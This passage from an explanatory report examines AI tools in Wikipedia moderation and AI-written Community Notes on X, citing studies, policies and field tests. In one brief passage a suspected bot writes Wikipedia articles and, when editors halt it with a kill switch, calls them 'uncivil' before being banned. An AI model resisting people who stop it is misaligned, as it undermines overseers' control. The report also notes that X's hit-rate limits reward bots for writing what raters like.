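| Ordinary, 1 in 50 bad | 20 | 14 | 147 | 9% |
| Ordinary, 1 in 20 bad | 50 | 35 | 143 | 20% |
| Added by beginners | 250 | 175 | 113 | 61% |

The last row is only a rough guide, because the tool's error rates may differ for beginners' citations. Still, the same checker could be a nuisance on a well-kept article and useful to someone reviewing new edits.

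Alaexis's benchmark had only about 100 checks, and the script had 14 active users in spring 2026, so these tools are still at an early stage. The Foundation has been exploring a larger version. Editors using the visual editor added citations in 78,460 English Wikipedia edits in December 2025, according to *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation's public site for tracking its software work. A model that could check half of those edits would assess about one a minute.

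The tests also showed that it isn't always clear whether a source supports a sentence. One sentence in the sample described Soundgarden as among the first grunge bands to sign to a major label, when they joined A&M Records in 1989. It makes at least three or four claims, covering the signing, its date, A&M's status as a major label, and Soundgarden's place among grunge bands. The first fifty or so sentences contained 4.5 such claims on average, and about a quarter of the sources supported some claims but not others. An experienced editor might accept a source that covers the signing and treat A&M's status as common knowledge, while a model that requires explicit support for every claim could mark most of the sentence unsupported.

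The Foundation's tester tried gpt-oss-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, on 37 of these claims. It was good at recognising unsupported claims but too strict with supported ones. In one case it required evidence that the singer Sabrina Carpenter is American. In another, the disagreement was over whether a few examples in a source justified the word "many" in the article. Two editors could reasonably disagree about that too, so even a citation check that looks simple can turn into an argument about wording.

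Stronger models check citations better, but they still have trouble with meaning. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) tested eight models on nine types of error in scientific citations. Their mistakes were concentrated in the types that require understanding a passage's meaning, and letting the models reason before answering helped most with those types. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the best closed ones, so Wikipedia volunteers could run and inspect a citation checker without depending on one company's service.

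*Deploy Source Verification as an experimental suggestion*, another Phabricator page, describes the Foundation's plan to show doubtful citations to English Wikipedia editors with at least 250 edits. *Build PoC for integrating LLM-generated Source Verification suggestions into Suggestion Mode* records that the developers had a working mock-up in August 2026, but the deployment task is still open. Unlike the beginners who were shown Tone Check, these editors can recognise a false alarm. The feature would still only flag problems, which is the lowest level of authority. Alaexis advised caution about an automatic filter on edits, because its mistakes could discourage newcomers.

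### Contradictions between articles

A model can also look for contradictions within Wikipedia. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a system that does this for English Wikipedia. CLAIRE starts with a short factual claim and searches the encyclopedia for related passages, using what it finds to guide further searches. It can also look up unfamiliar terms or work out which of several people a name refers to. It then scores how likely the claim is to be inconsistent, from 0 to 1, and shows the evidence to a person.

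The researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts from a November 2024 copy of Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of them as real contradictions. Semnani and colleagues therefore estimate that at least about 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts contradict something else in it, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%. The true rate could be higher because CLAIRE will have missed some contradictions. About half of its flags were right, a far higher share than for the bias detectors in the arithmetic above, even though contradictions are rare.

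Most of the contradictions were mundane. The researchers put together a separate set of 955 facts that were more likely to be inconsistent, and people confirmed 331 contradictions among them. About 55% of these were numerical, and many of those were off by one. One article gave the architect Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, while another gave a birth date that made him 34. An editor can check a reliable biography and fix a mistake like this without much argument.

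CLAIRE did less well on this harder set. Given one inconsistent and one consistent fact from the test half, it would score the inconsistent one higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It mixed up people with the same name. It also flagged cases in which historians or scientists legitimately disagree, and sometimes treated one person's belief as contradicting another's. The last two kinds of mistake are especially relevant to disputes, because Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires editors to report significant views that conflict. A model with the power to make articles consistent could remove a real disagreement while appearing to correct an error.

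Eight experienced editors tried CLAIRE as a browser extension. Each spent 30 minutes on one article with it and 30 minutes on another without it, using any other tools they liked. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight felt more confident. The researchers chose articles they knew contained several contradictions, so the gain would probably be smaller on an average article. The editors complained mainly about speed, false alarms and the interface.

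### Ratings of news outlets

A publication's reliability is harder to test, because there is no single passage to look up. Researchers usually compare models' ratings with those of services such as NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, whose human reviewers assess news outlets. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, and also examined which words and contexts the models associated with credibility. Those associations matter because a model can reach the same rating as an expert without doing any of the expert's checks.

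*LLMs left, right, and center* (2024) asked GPT-4 to label outlets' politics from their web addresses alone, then compared the labels with Media Bias/Fact Check's. A web address contains almost nothing about an outlet's reporting, so any agreement would come mostly from what GPT-4 had learned about the outlet in training, possibly including the published ratings themselves. The researchers expected popularity to matter because GPT-4 would have seen more about well-known outlets. If so, its ratings would be least reliable for obscure local and foreign publications, which editors are also least likely to know.

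In a 2025 conference paper, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer examined both the accuracy and the political bias of models' credibility ratings. Accuracy and bias need separate tests, because a model can follow expert ratings closely and still be unfair to one side. Suppose experts rate four left-leaning outlets 90, 70, 50 and 30, and give four right-leaning outlets the same scores. A model gives the left-leaning outlets the same ratings as the experts but rates each right-leaning outlet 10 points lower. The correlation between its ratings and the experts' is 0.98, where 1 would be perfect. But if editors accepted only outlets that the model rated at least 65, they would accept the left-leaning outlet that experts rated 70 and reject the right-leaning outlet with the same expert rating.

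To find a skew like this, researchers have to compare a model's ratings of left-leaning and right-leaning outlets that experts rated the same. A difference between the two groups' average ratings wouldn't prove bias, because one group might really be less accurate. Even perfect agreement with the experts wouldn't prove the model is fair, because the experts could be biased too.

Even an unbiased rating gives an outlet a single score, whereas Wikipedia's editors judge a source by the claim it is cited for. A tram operator's website, for example, is a good source for the tram's timetable but a poor one for its effect on traffic.

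The Foundation's reference-risk model, which is not a language model, scores a website by how well citations to it survive later edits. In a test that a developer posted to Phabricator in *[SPIKE] Investigate technical feasibility of surfacing Reference Score suggestions within Suggestion Mode*, YouTube scored 0.69 and The Guardian 0.91. A Mexican museum's website scored 0.97, but that score was based on only six pages, compared with 185,332 for The Guardian. The museum may well be an excellent source, but citations to a little-used website can also survive because nobody has looked at them, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

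### Wikipedia's public list of discussed sources

English Wikipedia's perennial sources list, which dates from 2018, summarizes past discussions about contested sources. According to *Perennial sources list*, it sorts sources into five categories of reliability based on public discussion, but the categories are only guidance.

The entry for the Ukrainian television channel 112 Ukraine, in *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/1*, shows how editors can correct a decision. In 2019 they held a request for comment on a group of sources associated with Russian disinformation and agreed overwhelmingly to deprecate them, which means that editors should generally stop citing them. In 2020 someone pointed out that the 2019 discussion had never specifically considered 112 Ukraine. Editors discussed it again and reached a rough consensus that it was "generally unreliable", which is how it is now listed.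 Anyone can read the objection, see how editors answered it and start another discussion.

Wikipedia's list of perennial sources has plenty of faults. In *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/Archive 11*, an archive of the list's discussion page, an editor complained that it was too long and that some entries relied on discussions that had few participants or were more than five or ten years old. The list also omits most publications. According to *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, a source may be missing because it is obviously good, obviously bad, too specialised or simply overlooked. A model could rate all the missing sources in an afternoon, and it might rate some of the old entries more accurately than the list does.

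But an editor who disagrees with a model's rating has much less to respond to. The model can give reasons, but they may not be what produced the score, and a new version may give a different score without anyone deciding to change it. Models would be more useful for finding entries that need another look, collecting an outlet's published corrections and summarising old discussions, with the rating left to editors. Software can act on editors' existing decisions without a model. *Citation Watchlist* (Harej and Ocaasi, 2024), for example, offers a script that marks edits that add links to questionable sources.

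### Paywalled, offline and non-English sources

The Foundation's tests suggest that a model can't read, and so can't check, the sources for nearly half of new citations. The tester began with 300 edits from December 2025, of which 292 were still available. Another 41 dropped out: 20 cited something with no web address, such as a book, 8 had no clear claim attached, and 13 didn't seem to contain a new citation. Of the remaining 251 web pages, 192 appeared to load, and most of the others blocked the request. Some of the pages that loaded showed only a paywall or the abstract of a research paper.

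Archived copies help with dead links, but in *[Signal] Identify cases where reference does not support published claim*, a Foundation contributor noted that websites have started to block the Internet Archive too. Alaexis's script lets an editor who has access to a book or paywalled article paste in the text. When the text isn't available, a checker should report that it could not check the citation. If it treats a source it couldn't open as one that doesn't support the claim, it will penalise editors for citing good books and journals.

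A model can often read a foreign-language source better than the editors can. About 10% of the beginners' claims in the Foundation's sample cited non-English pages, and after translation these supported the claims about as often as the English ones did. In the Taiwanese news report *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, 林 (2026) describes an AI-written English Wikipedia passage about a beetle that cited real German and French sources. Both were off topic, and the French one was about a different species. A multilingual checker might have caught this quickly, but a model that works well in French may not work as well in a language with much less training text. Quaremba, Rechkemmer and colleagues point out in *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages* that research on finding claims without citations has largely overlooked such languages, and that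 organisations with little money can't afford large models.

Missing sources cause the most harm when a model has to judge due weight. Suppose 20 good sources support one view and 5 support another, but 15 of the 20 are books or paywalled papers and all 5 on the other side are free online. A model that can read only free pages finds 5 sources for each view and might recommend equal space, even if it reads every page correctly. At the September 2026 panel, the art historian Oliver Wunsch described a similar bias in students' work: chatbots favoured free online sources over authoritative books and paywalled scholarship. Citation checkers could worsen this bias if editors began to prefer sources that the software can confirm.

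## Language models in Wikipedia editors' discussions

Bias detectors and citation checkers work on an article's text, which editors argue about on talk pages and noticeboards. English Wikipedia's community has decided to keep language models out of most of those arguments. Some of its objections would still apply even if a model's arguments were good.

### What English Wikipedia allows

English Wikipedia restricted AI-written text twice in four months. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the first rule, which became a guideline on 24 November 2025 and covered only new articles generated "from scratch". An editor could still paste a generated paragraph into an existing article. On 20 March 2026, editors adopted a guideline against using models to generate or rewrite any article content. They backed it by 40 votes to 2, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans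 AI-Generated Content*.

Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed the new guideline, was mainly worried about scale. In Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026), Lebleu points out that an AI agent can run all day and disrupt far more pages than a person can, even a person using a model. A suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles earlier that month. According to Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*, some editors used a string of code known as a "kill switch" to stop the bot, which responded by calling them "uncivil". Editors then banned the account. Hannah Clover, Wikimedian of the Year in 2024, liked the guideline because it was simple and clear, while David Lovett, another veteran editor, thought it wasn't strict enough.

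English Wikipedia's guideline against writing articles with large language models has two exceptions. Editors may accept a model's refinements to their own writing if they review them and the model adds no content, and they may use a model to translate articles from other Wikipedias under separate guidance. German Wikipedia adopted a similar ban in February 2026, with exceptions for machine translation, error detection and research. According to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, almost two-thirds of participants supported it, so the German ban met much more opposition than the English one.

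Since August 2025, editors of English Wikipedia have also been able to nominate suspected AI-written articles for speedy deletion, which skips the usual discussion. *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026) reports that editors have since extended speedy deletion to "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages" and added more technical signs to look for. The editor who closed the discussion of this change noted some ambiguity about whether the consensus covered computer code.

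Another default settles disputes over AI-generated text without a ruling on the merits. An editor who wants to remove a passage ordinarily has to explain what is wrong with it. But according to Wikipedia's information page on large language models, if text almost certainly came from a model, editors can remove it without finding a false sentence in it, and anyone who wants to keep it must show that it complies with policy. Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content also allows editors to revert a person's past edits without reviewing them, for instance if that person is blocked for AI use. Anyone can restore the text after checking it.

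Under a separate rule for talk pages, editors should not have a model generate their comments, though they may use one to refine how they express their own ideas. Other editors may strike out or collapse comments that are obviously generated, and repeat offenders risk a block. The restriction predates the March 2026 vote, since Wiki Education's review of 2025 already listed talk page discussions among the places where English Wikipedia prohibited generative AI.

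Neither the guideline nor the information page mentions closers. A 2024 version of Wikipedia's advice on closing discussions says closers should be impartial, understand the whole discussion and know every policy that participants cite. A closer could meet that standard after using a model to sort a long thread, but not by posting a generated summary of a thread they hadn't read. The rule against generated comments arguably covers closing statements too, but a rule that named them would be better.

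| Use of a model | Position on English Wikipedia in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Writing or rewriting article text | Prohibited |
| Basic copyediting of one's own text | Allowed, with human review |
| Translating from another Wikipedia | Allowed, under separate guidance |
| Generating a talk page comment | Not allowed; others may strike or collapse it |
| Correcting the grammar of one's own comment | Allowed, with a warning about changed meaning |
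| Closing a discussion | No mention in the AI guideline or information page |

### The Foundation's plans and Wales's experiment

The Wikimedia Foundation has been keener on AI than many volunteers, but its AI strategy, published in April 2025, leaves decisions to editors. The strategy aims to automate tedious parts of moderation and translation, make information easier to find, and guide newcomers, which would give volunteers more time to deliberate and reach consensus. *Machine assistance*, Wikimedia's guide for designers, sorts features by whether a model flags (as in Tone Check), recommends or generates something, and has no category for models that make decisions.

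Even so, editors objected in June 2025 to the Foundation's trial of AI-written summaries at the top of articles. The Foundation wanted to help readers who find the articles too technical, but editors feared that machine-written text in the most prominent place on the page would damage Wikipedia's reputation for accuracy. The Foundation paused the trial after what Futurism, a technology news site, later described as a rebellion. The summaries also raised a problem of due weight, because reducing a long article to a few sentences means choosing which views to leave out. On a contested subject, editors may have spent years arguing about which views to include.

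In August 2025, Jimmy Wales made the more modest suggestion that volunteers who review new drafts could offer feedback similar to what ChatGPT gave him on a rejected draft. Reviewers often reject drafts with a standard message, which may not tell a newcomer what to fix. According to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Reject Founder's AI Review Proposal* (2025), ChatGPT's answer misidentified Wikipedia's policies, suggested sources that didn't exist and recommended press releases, which policy rules out. Editors argued that bad automated advice would undermine a project built on people helping each other.

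Wales's defenders replied that the standard messages already weren't helping newcomers, and that a tentative list of possible reasons would be no worse. They were right about the messages, but wrong advice can be worse than vague advice if a newcomer spends hours following it, and newcomers are the least able to spot errors. Current models would make fewer errors, and a reviewer could check the explanation before sending it, though checking would use up some of the time saved.

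Wikipedia editors also need help with their discussions. *An exclusive club* by Bri, Smallbones and colleagues (2026) appeared in the same issue of The Signpost as an essay by Lodewijk, a Dutch Wikimedian who researches deliberative democracy. Lodewijk finds requests for comment exhausting and thinks they are used for too much at once: generating ideas, refining wording, measuring support, changing minds and making the outcome legitimate. One veteran editor may have to find the consensus in two hundred comments on a large wiki, while discussions on small wikis can end because nobody replies.

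A model could help by organising the two hundred comments. Using one to add generated participants to a quiet discussion on a small wiki would be a mistake, because it would make five people look like a community. Lodewijk also writes that 150 participants is a meaningful turnout on English Wikipedia. By that standard, the 42 votes on the AI guideline were few, though the result was so one-sided that a larger turnout probably wouldn't have reversed it.

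### Why editors object to generated arguments

Wikipedia's editors have an informal understanding that people put enough work into their contributions that others don't have to clean up after them. Generated comments break this understanding because they can take seconds to produce and much longer to answer. If a comment makes six points, each citing a policy and taking five minutes to check, the other side spends 30 minutes on something its author may not have read. The author can then reply with another generated comment straight away.

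They can also misstate policy, as ChatGPT did for Wales. A new editor usually can't spot the error, and a comment full of confident references to policy may look more authoritative than it is.

A better model would make fewer such mistakes, but a generated comment would still hide what the editor thinks. To reach a consensus, editors have to find out what the others object to and what would satisfy them. If someone posts an argument they don't believe, refuting it won't change their mind. They may also abandon a compromise that a model accepted on their behalf.

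Editors expect even Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, to explain himself. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) reports that in November 2025 Wales called for a more neutral opening to the article "Gaza genocide", one noting that some governments, NGOs and legal bodies had described Israel's actions as genocide and others had rejected that description. One editor replied, "Show your homework and argue your position", which a person can't do if they can only paste in another answer from a language model.

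By autumn 2025 these problems were taking up a lot of volunteers' time. The Signpost's *Discussion report* (2025) found a large increase in disputes involving language models, which featured in a significant share of the conduct cases on one of Wikipedia's main noticeboards. In one case, an editor in trouble over a list of city councillors was trying to learn Wikipedia's many policies while being accused of breaking them. The editor used a model to write a reply, which understandably annoyed many of the participants, though it is also easy to see why someone in that position would want help.

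People who write in a second language have a stronger case for using a model. Well-put arguments fare better in Wikipedia's discussions, so a fluent writer has an advantage over someone who knows the sources better but writes awkward English. The information page lets non-native speakers use a model to check grammar or translate unfamiliar words, although it recommends a grammar checker or machine translation tool over a chatbot.

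Editors with disabilities can make a similar case. Someone who has dyslexia or finds typing painful might dictate rough notes and have a model turn them into a readable comment. The information page doesn't mention disability, but the exception should include these editors because it covers anyone refining their "authentic ideas", with second-language writers only as an example.

Other editors see only the finished comment, however, and can't easily tell whether a model tidied its wording or generated its content. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, an advice page by volunteers who remove AI-written text, cites research in which heavy users of language models identified AI-written articles about 90% of the time. It concludes that an expert who tags ten pages has probably made one false accusation. This holds only if about half of the pages the expert checks are AI-written. If 10 out of 100 comments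 are generated and the expert is as accurate with comments as with articles, the expert will correctly flag nine of them but also flag nine of the 90 that people wrote, so half of the accusations will be false. People who used a model only to fix their English may be accused disproportionately often.

The guide gives better advice on what to do next, which is to ask the editor to make the argument in their own words. The reply shows whether the editor has a view of their own, whoever wrote the first comment. An editor writing in a second language could answer in their first language and post a machine translation beside it.

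Encouraging people to disclose their use of a model would help too. In another case in The Signpost's report, an editor complained of harassment because others kept accusing them, correctly, of using a language model. Most participants minded the repeated denials more than the use of the model, which they didn't consider a breach of policy. Strict penalties for AI comments could easily lead more people to deny using a model.

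### Predicting which disputes will escalate

A model could also read a discussion without posting in it and warn volunteers that a dispute is getting worse. De Kock and Vlachos tested an early version of this idea. They found 7,425 talk page disputes through the tags that editors put on articles with disputed accuracy or neutrality, and collected another 201 that had gone to mediation. The task was to distinguish the two groups using the conversation before any mediation. Because escalated disputes tend to be longer, they compared each one with up to ten others of the same length.

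Each score below is the area under a precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flags that are correct, averaged over strict and loose settings. A perfect model would score 1.

| What the model used | Score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.121 |
| Toxic language | 0.140 |
| Positive and negative words | 0.150 |
| All words, ignoring their order | 0.213 |
| Signs of politeness and collaboration, and how they changed | 0.281 |
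| A neural network that read the conversation comment by comment | 0.373 |
| The same network, with editors' notes on their edits | 0.400 |

Rudeness was a poor predictor of whether a dispute would escalate. The researchers suggest that some comments that look toxic out of context are just spirited discussion, and that challenging someone's credentials may even help to resolve a dispute. Frequent use of "you" was associated with escalation, and hedging with disputes that stayed on the talk page.

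Even the best model would have been hard to rely on. In the test set, 46 disputes had escalated. If the model had flagged that many, about 15 of the flags would have been right. About 14% of the disputes in that set had escalated, compared with under 3% of all those collected. At the lower rate, the same model would flag about 114 out of 1,000 disputes, and about nine of those flags would be right. A false alarm would do little harm if it only prompted a volunteer to look at a thread, but volunteers are scarce.

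The network performed even worse early in a conversation, when a mediator could do the most good. On conversations of more than ten comments, it scored 0.292 when given the whole exchange and 0.198 when given only the first half.

Some of the predictive words may also reflect how the researchers built the dataset. In the model that ignored word order, "npov" was by far the strongest sign that a dispute would not escalate. Mentioning neutrality might calm people down, but the model may also have partly learned to tell how each dispute was collected. The researchers found the disputes that didn't escalate through tags that often concern neutrality, and the escalated ones through the mediation archive.

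Escalation is also an imperfect measure of failure, because some people give up and others don't know that mediation exists. When the researchers read 35 of the disputes and judged whether each was constructive, their judgments matched the label in 25.

The neural network dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and a current model would almost certainly understand the conversations better. In *An LLM Feature-based Framework for Dialogue Constructiveness Assessment*, Zhou, Farag and Vlachos (2024) had GPT-4 label comments for features such as counterarguments, compromises, politeness and uncertainty. A simple statistical model then used these labels, along with some automatic word counts, to predict the outcome. A volunteer who wants to know why a thread received a warning can trace the model's prediction back to named features.

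Zhou and colleagues applied the method to escalation on talk pages, to debates about deleting articles, and to conversations meant to make people more open-minded. Overall, the method did at least as well as neural networks that read the text directly, and it relied less on superficial patterns.

### Simulating the editors

Another way to test whether models understand a discussion is to have them continue it. In *Wiki-Talkie*, Fucci, Bacciu and colleagues (2026), mostly researchers at Amazon, asked models to write the next comment as a particular Wikipedia editor. They collected more than 90,000 talk page threads in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, then tested four unnamed leading models on up to 5,000 threads per language.

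In the baseline condition, the researchers told the model only that it was a Wikipedia editor. In other conditions, they added the editor's self-description, a summary of how the editor behaves in discussions, that summary with the reasoning behind it, or 5 to 20 of the editor's earlier comments. The earlier comments helped most. Self-descriptions generally made the wording less like the real editor's, probably because the models included irrelevant personal details.

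The overlap in wording between generated and real comments never exceeded 0.154 on a scale from 0 to 1. A good reply can share few words with the real one, because there are many reasonable ways to answer a comment. The researchers cared more about whether the models made the same kinds of contribution as people, such as asking for a change, giving information or rejecting an idea. They measured the gap between the models' mix of contributions and people's, where zero meant the mixes were identical. Earlier comments reduced the gap to 0.085 for one model in English, the best result in the study. Without any information about the editor, the average gap in English was 0.188.

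The models differed from people in consistent ways. Requests made up a larger share of their contributions, by as much as 17.7 percentage points, and so did promises to do something. Negative responses made up a smaller share, by between 2 and 10.4 points, while positive responses were about as common as in the human comments. The models' comments were also longer than the human ones in every condition, which supports the complaint about how long generated comments take to answer.

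If a mediator used these simulated editors to rehearse a compromise, the compromise would probably look more acceptable than it was. The same tendency is a risk when a real editor asks a model to write a comment for them. The model could turn "No, this source is unusable" into a polite request for further discussion, and the other side might not realise that the editor would never accept the source.

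The threads in the dataset averaged just over three comments and about two people. Simulating the next reply in such a short exchange is very different from following a request for comment with two hundred comments and several overlapping proposals.

### Predicting an outcome and judging an argument

A model that predicts outcomes well may still be bad at deciding them. Suppose that the majority gets its way in 90 out of 100 deletion debates, and that in the other ten the closer sides with a minority that has better arguments. A model that always sides with the majority will be right 90% of the time, but wrong in all ten cases where the closer's judgement made a difference.

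Hiding the votes doesn't fully solve this. In Zhou and colleagues' example of a deletion debate, the word "VOTE" replaces each editor's "keep" or "delete". But one editor then writes that the article "should be kept", so a model can still work out which side has more supporters. Zhou and colleagues did have GPT-4 grade the quality of the arguments from 0 to 10, but the grade was for the discussion as a whole, so it doesn't show which side argued better.

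Closers are supposed to make that distinction. In one of the conduct cases The Signpost reported, some people opposed a penalty because an unregistered user had proposed it. The closer gave those objections limited weight because they had no basis in policy. A model trained to predict results might learn that this kind of objection often succeeds, and wrongly count it in favour of the side that made it.

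A better test would use discussions in which the larger side lost. Researchers could remove the closing statement, ask a model which arguments deserve weight under policy and why, and have experienced closers compare its answer with the original statement without knowing which is which. They could then change how many people made each argument but keep the arguments the same. Numbers carry some weight under Wikipedia's advice to closers, so the model's conclusion might reasonably become more or less firm, but it shouldn't reverse whenever the majority changes sides.

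Even experienced editors don't always agree on the right answer. When editors reviewed one disputed closure in 2025, 11 endorsed it and 6 wanted to overturn it. A model can't be expected to match a single correct ruling in such a case, but it should be able to give reasons for its choice that both groups could check against Wikipedia's policies.

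## AI-written notes on X, judged by human raters

English Wikipedia lets editors use a model for little more than tidying their own prose, whereas X has invited models to write Community Notes. On 1 July 2025, X promised "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge," as quoted in PC Gamer's *X's latest terrible idea allows AI chatbots to propose community notes* (2025). The automated accounts, called AI note writers, can propose notes but not rate them. People's ratings determine which notes appear, so AI notes are at level 3, proposing a text. By June 2026, though, AI was writing more than half of the notes X displayed. Models were also choosing which posts to address and withdrawing some notes before raters had reached a verdict.

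The main argument for AI notes is speed. Laprevotte points out that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had happened, so most people who liked or shared a misleading post did so before it had a note.

### From a request to a displayed note

X users can request a note on a post. Chuai, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Request a Note* that X alerts the most successful human writers when a post gets enough requests. X also offers requested posts to AI note writers, and it counts indirect signals, such as replies asking Grok whether a post is true.

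*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's Community Notes team, describes the system in detail. AI note writers receive posts through four feeds. In June 2026, the smallest feed averaged 428 posts a day, all with strong demand for a note, and the largest averaged 24,389, with only weak signs of demand. The median post was about three hours old in the largest feed and ten hours old in the smallest.

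The developer nathanpmyoung, in *World's First AI Community Note*, describes how the bot behind that note worked:

1. Research. Perplexity, a model that searches the web, finds articles about the post and summarises them with links.
2. Draft. Claude Sonnet 4 decides whether the post needs a note and, if so, writes one of under 280 characters.
3. Check the source. The bot opens the link, and Claude checks that the page supports the note.
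4. Filter. Claude rejects notes on sarcastic or rhetorical posts, notes that make only minor corrections, and notes saying that something did not happen.
5. Submit. The bot sends the surviving note to X.

The last filter in step 4 was needed because the bot tended to deny that events had happened based on only a few search results. X labels the note as AI-generated. Human contributors then rate it, and the bridging algorithm scores it the same way as a note written by a person.

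X's developer documentation lists functions for finding posts, evaluating drafts and submitting notes, but none for rating them. Bots can write only about posts in their feeds, while people can write about any post. Bots also can't submit a note arguing that a post is not misleading.

A new bot has to pass a test on its 50 most recent drafts before raters see any of its notes. At least 95% of the drafts must have working links, and a classifier must find no harassment or abuse in at least 98%. Another model, called ClaimOpinion, predicts whether raters will find the drafts helpful. Thirty-two of the 65 accounts that began this process went on to publish notes.

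After that, the number of notes a bot can submit depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − not helpful notes) / all notes

X calculates a bot's hit rate by subtracting its not helpful notes from its helpful ones and dividing by its total, leaving out notes that have fewer than ten ratings and no verdict. A bot with 15 helpful and 5 not helpful notes out of 100 has a hit rate of 10% and can submit 50 notes a day. With 24 helpful and 4 not helpful, its hit rate is 20% and its limit is 500. This tenfold increase gives developers a strong reason to have their bots write whatever raters like.

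### Collaborative notes

In February 2026 X began testing a version in which people help revise the model's draft. According to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026), Grok drafts a note when a contributor with "top writer" status requests one. Other contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes. The system may then produce a new version, depending on the suggestions and any new developments in the story.

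In collaborative notes, people give advice and the model decides what to do with it, which partly reverses the usual roles. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, examined all 19,146 versions of these notes, on 10,600 posts, up to 5 May 2026. Grok adopted 37.7% of the suggestions that criticised a source and 31.3% of the editorial ones, but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgement. That seems a reasonable way to edit a factual note. But about a fifth of all suggestions concerned Community Notes policy, mainly whether the post needed a note, and redrafting can't satisfy someone who thinks it didn't.

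Feedback helped the notes improve. Final versions scored higher on average than first versions, and notes with more revisions improved more. Among 285 revisions that adopted at least one suggestion, those that adopted a challenge to a claim gained about 0.085 more on the helpfulness score, other things being equal. Suggestions from strongly partisan raters were associated with smaller gains.

Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes from the same period. X gives every revision its own identifier, so a post with five drafts can count as five notes, which may account for some of the gap. A bigger problem is the shortage of raters. The median collaborative note had 5 raters across all its versions, while Miller and colleagues say that a note effectively needs 10 ratings to become helpful. Only 40.9% of the people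 who rated a first version also rated the second.

De and colleagues suggest carrying some of the earlier ratings forward, using people who rated both versions to estimate how the other raters' views would change. This could work for small edits, but it would be risky when Grok has changed the main claim, since people who approved the first draft haven't approved the new one. Collaborative notes seem to reach neglected posts, since 76.5% of the posts that had one had no other proposed note.

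### Li and Bakker's field test

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok-4-fast gathered evidence from the web and X, and GPT-5-mini decided whether to write a note and drafted it. The bot declined 29.0% of the posts it received because people were unlikely to see them as misleading, and another 6.9% for lack of evidence. It did not look at other notes on the same post.

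The bot published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with the 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. Only 814 of the posts had both kinds of note.

| | All ratings | Only raters who rated every note on the post |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of AI notes | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Average score of human notes | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Statistically significant difference in score? | No | Yes |
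| AI notes reaching helpful status | 13.07% | 2.40% |
| Human notes reaching helpful status | 18.02% | 1.89% |

The first column shows the results on X. The scores were about equal, but X displayed a larger share of the human notes than of the AI notes. The AI notes were at a disadvantage because the bot could not write one until enough users had flagged the post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came first. The median human note received 51 ratings, and the median AI note received 22.

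The algorithm's penalty on notes with few ratings therefore cost the AI notes more. By Laprevotte's formula, the median notes keep these shares of the score that their average ratings would otherwise earn:

AI note: 22 / (22 + 8.97) = 0.71

human note: 51 / (51 + 8.97) = 0.85

Suppose raters like an AI note and a human note equally, and each would score 0.50 without this penalty. With it, the AI note scores 0.36, below the 0.40 threshold, and stays hidden, while the human note scores 0.43 and appears under the post.

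For the second column, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, so that each note on a post had the same raters. The AI notes scored higher on average. This restriction left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes on 663 posts, or about eight ratings per note, which is why both averages fell and hardly any notes reached 0.40. The difference in the share of notes reaching helpful status, 2.40% against 1.89%, was not statistically significant.

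The second comparison is better evidence of which notes raters prefer, and the first is better evidence of what X's readers saw. Neither shows a large gap in quality. In 21,978 cases where the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two tied 71.0% of the time, the AI note won 15.8%, and the human note won 13.2%.

The AI notes' advantage also depended on the rater's politics. Li and Bakker divided raters into three groups by their past ratings and estimated the advantage in each group on the rating scale from 0 to 1. It was about 0.10 among neutral raters and almost as much among left-leaning ones, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. This is still a good result for a system that requires agreement across camps, since no group on average preferred the human notes.

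Raters can attach reasons to their ratings. They were more likely to credit AI notes than human notes with good sources (58.2% against 51.2%) and less likely to call them argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3%). They marked AI notes as unnecessary more often (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the bot had corrected a joke or an opinion. The tag for incorrect information showed no significant difference, at 24.0% for AI notes and 22.6% for human ones. The complaint percentages count only ratings below fully "helpful", so 24.0% is not the share of AI notes that were wrong. The results suggest that raters liked the AI notes more for their tone and sources than for greater accuracy.

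### Why R Street's figures look better for AI

The R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours leaving moderation to platforms, reached a more enthusiastic conclusion in *AI Writers on Community Notes*. The paper covers 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, but AI note writers produced only 31,464 of these, through 24 accounts, and humans wrote the rest.

| What the percentage measures | AI notes | Human notes |
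|---|---|---|
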